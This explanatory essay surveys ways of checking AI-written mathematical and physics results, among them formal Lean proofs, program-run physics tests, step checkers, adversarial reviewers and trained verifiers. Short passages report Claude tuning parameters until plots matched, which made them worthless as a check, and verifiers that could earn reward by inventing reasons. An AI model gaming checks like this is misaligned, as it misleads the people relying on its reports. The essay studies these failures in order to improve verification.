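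These differences do not cast doubt on the final theorem, because the weaker Lean lemma was enough to complete the Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. But the stronger version of Lemma 8.6 has not been machine-checked. A mathematician who cites it, or who learns the method from the paper, relies on a written argument that still needs ordinary peer review.

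The mismatches arise because a model revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts a proof of the theorem, and the kernel does not check whether that proof follows the paper. If the written proof contains an error, the model can pass only by departing from it. The accepted proof makes the theorem more certain, but it can also make a faulty paper look verified.

The Navier–Stokes claim remained contested in late November. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) describes it as a controversial solution to one case of the problem. The dispute is partly about credit. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denied. For the mathematics, the final formal statement is the most important thing for experts to examine. If it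 expresses the prize question and the kernel correctly accepted its proof, the result is true even if the paper contains mistakes. Both examples in the study concern intermediate results, so they don't settle whether the final statement is the right one.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A month later, on October 6, OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI published only the results it judged significant. Andrew Sutherland of MIT argued that it should also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

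Fewer than half of the main results had a Lean proof. DeMillo and Lipton count 162 machine-verified papers, or 22% of the manuscripts, while Infobae gives the repository's own figure as about 42% of the main results. The two figures roughly agree if the 162 are main results, since 162 is 44% of the 372 families. The practice had been stricter in August, when each of the ten results in OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science* came with a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). In its own paper, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and their formalizations.

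OpenAI said the results in its October release were at different stages of verification and warned that those without a Lean proof could contain errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* quotes a company representative's estimate that about 50% were published without full verification. OpenAI had consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about how to publish the work, but the panel did not endorse the findings, according to International Business Times.

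OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. The company also revised 14 others. According to Infobae, the changes included repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and one updated citation. OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the errors, while Scientific American reported that experts had detected the error behind the withdrawals.

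Press accounts of the withdrawals, such as Mint's, do not mention whether any of the 17 papers had a Lean proof. It seems unlikely that the three withdrawn papers had one, at least for their main theorems. A faithful formal proof would have given OpenAI a valid argument for the theorem, which it could have used to repair the paper instead of withdrawing it. The 14 revised papers are harder to judge, because a formal proof can be correct while the written one contains a mistake, as in the polynomial exercise.

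The 17 papers are 2.4% of the release, but this figure counts only what people found and acted on in the first days, so it is not an estimate of the release's error rate. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results without Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts and found only seven relevant, and only one was verified in Lean. He expects mathematicians to take time to accept the results.

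The withdrawals also show how one error can spread through a collection of AI-written papers. Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that this did not surprise him. He thought OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first.

### The argument over formal proof

In 1979, DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof. DeMillo and Lipton now object to the whole approach of machine-checking proofs on three grounds: the specification, the regress of trust and the usefulness of a proof that nobody can read.

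Their example of a specification problem is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. The formula holds for a cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2), but V − E + F is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a cavity inside. Euler had no definition that excluded such shapes, and mathematicians took about another century to find a satisfactory one.

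The example supports their point that definitions are difficult, but Euler's proof was informal, and human readers accepted it. A proof in Lean would have needed a definition of "solid" first. If that definition had included picture frames, no valid proof would exist, and the failure to find one might have exposed the problem sooner. A definition that was too narrow would have let the proof pass, but the theorem would have covered fewer shapes than its readers supposed.

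The regress objection is that Lean is itself software, so it needs checking too. DeMillo and Lipton list what a reader must trust: the model's reasoning, its translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. All of these belong on the list except the model's reasoning, because the kernel checks the finished term wherever it came from. DeMillo and Lipton also cite Ken Thompson's 1984 demonstration that inspecting a program's code is not enough to establish that it can be trusted, since the tools that compile it may be compromised.

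Shared libraries are a particular concern. If one false statement gets into a library through a kernel bug or a bad axiom, any statement becomes provable from it. A mistranslated definition creates no contradiction, and theorems that use it remain valid, but they may not mean what their names suggest.

Advocates of formal proof can respond that the ordinary literature handles its own errors poorly. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026), Buzzard describes an erratum for a 1984 paper, in which the author admitted that a mistake in the last section left the proofs of all its theorems incomplete. The paper had more than 100 citations, and Buzzard wondered whose job it was to check the damage. Another user replied, "I fear 'nobody'". In a Lean library the dependencies are explicit, so after a faulty lemma is removed, a program can identify every proof that no longer works.

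Formalization also finds errors that experts have missed. Tao (2023) discovered one in his own paper while translating it into Lean. The argument used the expression ½ log((n − 1)/(n − k − 1)), which divides by zero when n = 3 and k = 2. The error affected only small values of n, and he could repair it by changing some constants.

In their third objection, DeMillo and Lipton assume that the specification and the software are perfect and ask what use the proof would then be. They argue that if nobody can read a machine-verified proof, it provides one bit of information, "verified" or "not verified". In their view, a proof is valuable because people learn methods from it that they can apply elsewhere.

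But that bit has mattered to leading mathematicians. In 2021 Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to validate one of his results, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). He wanted to convince himself that it was correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Thomas Hales wanted to convince the rest of the world of his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres.

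These successes don't automatically carry over to AI-produced formalizations. Scholze, Hales and Tao knew exactly which theorem they wanted to check, and people who understood the mathematics could compare the formal statement with it. When a model finds the result, writes the paper and produces the Lean code, there may be no one who can make that comparison.

DeMillo and Lipton do not want to ban Lean proofs, which they compare to long, tedious calculations. They propose that a company choose one theorem, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone who can defend its formal definitions and answer the audience's questions. Such questions would test the specification, which the kernel does not check.

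## How can a check be made less dependent on the generator?

A check depends least on the generator when a program computes the result and someone other than the generator chooses what to compute. These checks cover only part of most derivations. For the rest, people can split the text into pieces that a model checks separately, change what the reviewing model sees or has to do, train it on real errors, or ask an expert.

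### Physics tests that a program can run

Physicists often test a formula without following its derivation. Suppose a ball of mass m₁ and velocity v hits a ball of mass m₂ at rest. The collision is elastic, meaning that no energy turns into heat. A generator gives the velocities afterwards as

v₁ = (m₁ − m₂)v/(m₁ + m₂) and v₂ = 2m₂v/(m₁ + m₂).

The second formula is wrong because its numerator should be 2m₁. The table applies six tests. Those that need numbers use m₁ = 1 kg, m₂ = 2 kg and v = 3 m/s, for which the generator's formulas give velocities of −1 and 4 m/s.

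| Test | Requirement | Generator's formulas | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Both results are velocities | They are | pass |
| Limit of equal masses | First ball stops, second leaves at v | 0 and v | pass |
| Limit of a very heavy second ball | Second ball hardly moves | It moves at 2v | fail |
| Conservation of momentum | 3 kg m/s afterwards | 7 kg m/s | fail |
| Symmetry (same collision seen from a moving train) | Same v₂ as before | 2 m/s instead of 4 | fail |
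| Numerical simulation | v₂ = 2 m/s | 4 m/s | fail |

The symmetry test views the collision from a train moving at 3 m/s, where the first ball is at rest and the second hits it. The formula for the striking ball then gives the second ball a velocity of −1 m/s relative to the train, or 2 m/s relative to the ground. The simulation puts a stiff spring between the balls and applies Newton's laws in small time steps, without using either formula.

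Running several tests helps because they miss different errors. A units check can't detect that two masses have been swapped in a fraction, for example, and neither can a test with equal masses. But several tests can still share a misreading of the problem. If the problem was about two lumps of clay that stick together, the generator might give the correct formulas for an elastic collision instead. If it also wrote the tests, it would probably simulate the collision with a spring and require the first ball to stop when the masses are equal. All six tests would then pass because they would be based on the same misreading as the derivation.

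### DualityCert

When no simulation or experiment is available, a program can still compare quantities that must match. *DualityCert* (Yu, 2026) turned these matching conditions into exact computations for Seiberg duality, which relates pairs of theories that behave alike at low energies.

One condition is that two dual theories must have the same total when the R-charges of all their fermions (particles such as quarks) are cubed and added up. The R-charge is a number that describes how a particle behaves under a particular symmetry. The totals must match because each theory's total stays the same from high energies to low ones. In one example of Seiberg's original duality, the first theory has quarks with three colours and five flavours, and its dual has two colours, five flavours and 25 additional "meson" fields.

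| Theory | Fermions | Number | R-charge | Number × charge³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Gluinos | 8 | 1 | 8.00 |
| First | Quarks | 30 | −3/5 | −6.48 |
| Dual | Gluinos | 3 | 1 | 3.00 |
| Dual | Quarks | 20 | −2/5 | −1.28 |
| Dual | Mesons | 25 | −1/5 | −0.20 |

Both totals are 1.52. A generator that omitted the mesons would get 1.72 for the dual theory, and the program would reject the claim. DualityCert also compares other sums of this kind, checks the charges of the interaction terms, and makes a limited comparison of the theories' operators.

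A certificate means only that the tests found no contradiction, so the duality could still be false. For a typical valid pair, the program leaves 12 of the 23 conditions on its list open. It also takes the R-charges from the claim instead of deriving them. Any theory paired with an exact copy of itself passes every matching test, so Yu had to exclude copies separately.

In a preregistered study, Yu then gave language models 145 claims, each broken by a single change such as a deleted interaction term, and had them edit each claim until it received a certificate. DeepSeek-Chat succeeded 8.3% of the time with one attempt and 16.6% with up to five. Qwen-Plus went from 6.9% to 14.0%. Between attempts, the models were told only that the last one had failed, so these gains came from trying again with an exact filter. Feedback on which tests had failed added another 8.7 percentage points for Qwen-Plus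 but had no detectable effect on DeepSeek-Chat. DeepSeek-Chat repaired at most 7% of claims with two faults under any procedure Yu tried.

These figures measure how often a model could pass the program's tests, and some of the repaired claims may not be true dualities. They also don't measure how many faults the tests miss, because Yu kept only broken claims that the program had rejected.

### Checking the steps of a calculation

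A program can also check individual equations as a model writes them. The checker in *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) finds equations in the model's text and evaluates both sides numerically at sample values. If the sides differ, it deletes whatever the model wrote after the faulty step, adds a sentence such as "Wait, the line above is not correct" with the two values, and lets the model continue. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds and needs no language model.

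On 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, the checker raised the accuracy of three open models by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points. It found a violation in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. It also flagged many correct answers. For the largest model, it flagged over half of all answers although only 38% were wrong, so at least 15% of all answers were correct but flagged. Some of these probably contained a real error that the model later fixed. Others may be false alarms, since the checker ignores the problem's assumptions. For example, √(x² + 2x + 1) = x + 1 holds if x is positive, but the checker may test it at x = −3, where the two sides are 2 and −2.

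Elimelech and colleagues point out that local checks miss misread problems, wrong strategies and correct calculations that start from a false premise. In the rolling sphere example, the checker would miss the error. It skips equations with a single symbol on one side, because these are usually definitions, so it would skip the incorrect line, "I = 2/3 mr²", and find nothing wrong with the algebra that follows.

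In *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 50 solutions to each problem and then check them step by step. The model chose what to compute and, where possible, wrote a short program to recompute the step with SymPy, a computer algebra system. In one cosmology problem, this exposed an average that was wrong by a factor of σ, the width of the distribution.

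On 11 research-level problems, a single attempt was right 29.3% of the time. Using the SymPy checks to choose among the 50 solutions solved six problems (54.5%), compared with four for majority voting and three when the model simply judged whether each solution was correct. But on 14 somewhat easier problems, majority voting solved 11 and the SymPy method 10. With two other models, the SymPy method did at least as well as majority voting at every level, though all these comparisons involve only a handful of problems. SymPy also can't handle some of the mathematics that theorists use most, such as general tensor calculations and advanced path integrals.

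When the same model writes the solution and the test programs, an error in the solution can carry over into the tests. If the solution uses I = 2/3 mr² for a solid sphere instead of 2/5 mr², the test may only have SymPy confirm that g sin θ/(1 + 2/3) equals 3/5 g sin θ. That algebra is correct, so the test passes. A program that computes I by integrating over the whole sphere would expose the mistake, but only if the model writes one. In Schwartz's project, Claude instead adjusted parameters until the plots matched, which made their agreement worthless as a check.

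A check depends less on the generator when a person or another model writes the tests from the problem statement alone, before seeing the derivation. Keeping some tests hidden also helps. For 111 of the 145 claims, Yu's final check compared longer operators than the check the models faced during repairs.

### Splitting a proof into blocks

Many arguments contain few equations that a program could evaluate. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* instead organizes a proof like a formal one but keeps it in ordinary language. A model rewrites the proof as a series of blocks, each with its premises, argument and conclusion, then compares this version with the original and fixes discrepancies. A separate call checks each block, given only its premises, its argument and the statements of the results it uses. Finally, the model decides which of the reported problems are serious.

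In one olympiad proof, an early result showed that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all nonzero elements of S had the same sign, but {1, −2} satisfies the first condition and not the second. In a long proof, a reader may remember the early result as stronger than it was. In the rewritten version, its exact statement appears beside the argument that misuses it.

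The developers tested the method on 100 mathematics papers from arXiv whose authors had later corrected an error. The papers contained 109 known errors. Using GPT-5.4 mini, the developers ran the method eight times on each paper and counted an error as found if at least one run reported it. The method missed about 40% of the errors. Eight ordinary reviews by the same model missed more, and also reported more problems that matched no known error.

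A smaller test used GPT-5.5 to check 16 AI-written proofs in which expert referees had found 24 errors. One run of the method found 66% of these errors and an ordinary review found 54%, a difference of about three errors. Additional runs raised the method's share only to 71% and hardly changed the ordinary review's.

The method has weaknesses. If the model corrects a mistake without reporting it while rewriting the proof, the block passes although the original is wrong. A proof can also consist of sound blocks and prove the wrong theorem, so for the 16 proofs the developers added a separate comparison with the original problem. Finally, isolating a block doesn't supply knowledge the model lacks, so a model that accepts 2/3 mr² as the moment of inertia of a solid sphere will accept it in a short block too.

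### Deriving the result again

A reviewer can also ignore the derivation, solve the problem from scratch and compare results. This prevents a persuasive but wrong argument from influencing the reviewer. Agreement is weaker evidence that the result is correct when both derivations are likely to contain the same mistake.

Suppose a generator is right on 600 of 1,000 problems, and fresh derivations confirm 500 of the correct results. If the fresh derivations repeat only 1% of the 400 wrong results, the two agree on 504 problems, and 99% of the agreed results are correct. If they repeat 20%, the two agree on 580 problems, and only 86% of the agreed results are correct.

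In Koren's test problem, about incentives in university grading, two runs that never saw each other's output arrived at the same unusual formula for how one person's choices affect the accuracy of everyone's grades. Koren argues that this raises confidence in the formula, but the agreement is hard to interpret. Both runs used Claude Opus 4.8 and started from the same paper, which already contained an error bound based on the same matrix as the formula, so they might well have taken the same route whether or not it was right.

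The reviewer must not have access to the result in advance. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, warns that a system given that A leads to B can write a convincing chain of steps without deriving anything. Published results are a particular problem, because a model may reproduce them from its training data or find them online. Abram suggests hiding parts of the paper, removing identifying details and changing the notation.

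Even a fully independent derivation starts from the same problem statement, so it can't reveal that this was the wrong problem to solve. It also requires a reviewer that can solve the problem, which gives up the usual advantage that checking a solution is easier than generating one.

### Telling the reviewer to refute

Another approach is to ask the reviewer to refute a result instead of judging whether it is correct. In the adversarial method of Koren's *Theorist Toolbox*, Claude proposed results, OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) tried to refute them, and Koren decided which objections were valid. This exposed three false claims. The first was that an incentive property held in every case, but a small counterexample showed that it held only on average. The second was that a payment scheme could make the payments always balance, which a calculation ruled out. The third was that a certain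 estimate needed a special construction, when the standard one already had the desired property.

Codex also raised many false alarms. It treated standard conventions as mistakes, demanded unnecessary generality and exaggerated the importance of degenerate cases. Koren found that when an objection identified a real error, it usually included a concrete counterexample or pointed to a specific step that did not follow. He advises checking the algebra behind every objection. But a reviewer that finds no counterexample may not have searched in the right place.

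Koren changed both the reviewing model and the instructions, so his example can't show which change mattered. Song's experiment suggests that replacing the reviewer can help even without hostile instructions. Koren describes the mathematics in his draft as unverified, so the corrected claims may contain further errors.

### Training a verifier on real errors

A verifier can learn from mistakes that models have made. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts score proofs by an earlier DeepSeek model as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatal errors), and rewarded a verifier for matching the scores. The verifier could earn the full reward by giving the right score and inventing the reasons, so they trained a "meta-verifier" to check whether the reported problems existed. With its feedback, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as graded by the meta-verifier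 itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

Shao and colleagues then trained a generator against the verifier and used the generator's new proofs to improve the verifier. In the last two rounds, models replaced the human scorers. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the problems the verifier reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed none of them, the proof counted as correct.

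Experts gave the resulting model 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements. But if every analysis misses an error, the flawed proof enters the training data as correct, and the next verifier is trained to accept it. This becomes more likely the more strongly the models share a blind spot.

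*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used proofs from four generators to cover a wider range of errors. Three of these models also acted as judges, and a proof entered the training data only if all five of their verdicts agreed. This filter does not remove proofs on which the judges all make the same mistake. To limit such errors, people checked samples from each of 30 groups of proofs, sorted by source, prompt and generator, and rejected 12 groups in which the models' labels were too unreliable. In the accepted groups, human judgements matched 94.3% of the labels on average. At that rate, people would disagree with the labels of about 1,200 of the 20,904 training examples.

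Training nevertheless raised the largest verifier's accuracy on 238 human-labelled proofs from 72.5% to 82.4%, and raised the accuracy of two smaller verifiers by 5 to 7 points.

A more recent system in the style of DeepSeekMath-V2 took part in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra wrote the proofs, and two of them also served as verifiers. A proof passed only if it received a perfect score in all 16 of the verifiers' judgements. The official graders gave the system 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal threshold, with full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6.

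The system's own verifiers and a separate jury of models both put the total at about 32. The whole difference from the human graders' total came from Problems 3 and 6, and Moshkov and colleagues attribute it to a blind spot shared by the models. The blind spot was mild, because the models overrated the flawed proofs but still scored them as missing most of the solution. If the models gave full marks to the four solved problems, they gave the other two about 4 of 14 points, compared with 2 from the human graders.

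### Testing a verifier with planted errors

One can test a verifier before relying on it by inserting errors into correct derivations and counting how many it finds. Abram warns against using crude errors such as a flipped sign, because a verifier can catch them by checking the algebra without understanding the physics. He recommends errors that are algebraically consistent but physically wrong, such as a formula used outside the conditions under which it holds.

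The rolling sphere can be used to test a verifier on both crude and subtle errors. To make a crude error, one changes only the last line of the correct derivation to a = 3/5 g sin θ. The line before it contains 1/(1 + 2/5), which is 0.71, not 0.6, so a calculator is enough to find the mistake. To make a subtle error, one replaces 2/5 with 2/3 at the start and recalculates everything that follows. Every line then agrees with the one before, so a verifier has to know or work out the moment of inertia to find the error. A verifier might catch every crude error and miss all the subtle ones.

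A model told that a paper contains an error only has to find the most suspicious passage. In a real review it must also decide whether anything is wrong, which Abram considers far harder. A realistic test therefore includes some derivations without planted errors, and the model isn't told which ones those are.

Scoring needs some human work, because a planted change may be an acceptable alternative, and a reported error that nobody planted may be real. Abram proposes this kind of test but reports no results from it. Even a good result would cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

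### What experts add, and where to use their time

Experts can bring in knowledge that neither the derivation nor the reviewing model supplies. Oppenheim, for instance, knew older results that conflicted with Hsu's test. But experts also miss errors. Referees had accepted Hsu's paper, and all 109 errors in the arXiv collection got past the papers' own authors at first. One proof did not account for one of the two equations that define a surface. According to the correction, this affects the main result, which may or may not be true.

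Experts also disagree about how serious an error is. The 16 AI-written proofs in the smaller test came from a set of 39, each read by two or three mathematicians. The developers excluded one system's proofs because they contained so many errors. From the rest, they kept only those that the referees unanimously judged either essentially flawless or in need of major revision.

Expert time is best used on the problem statement, the assumptions and the list of tests, because these are short and determine everything else. An expert who reads "solid sphere" next to "I = 2/3 mr²" can catch in seconds an error that passes every later check of the algebra. Expert knowledge is also most useful here because the programs and step checks described above take the problem and its assumptions as given.

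Experts can also judge specific objections raised by a model, as Shao and colleagues had their experts do to speed up scoring. But an expert who reads only what a model has flagged will not see the errors it misses.

The expert should therefore spend some time reading a random sample of the derivations that passed, in full and without knowing the verifier's comments. If all 30 derivations in a sample are correct, one can be 95% confident that no more than about 10% of all accepted derivations are wrong, assuming that the expert misses nothing. Lowering that limit to 3% requires a sample of about 100, again with no errors.

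Sampling is practical when each check is quick. Yang and colleagues needed fewer than 100 hours of human work for their audits and estimate that labelling every proof by hand would have taken at least 1,200 hours, which works out to only about three and a half minutes per proof. Schwartz needed hours to confirm a single error in Claude's calculation. At that pace, a sample of 30 research derivations would take an expert weeks.
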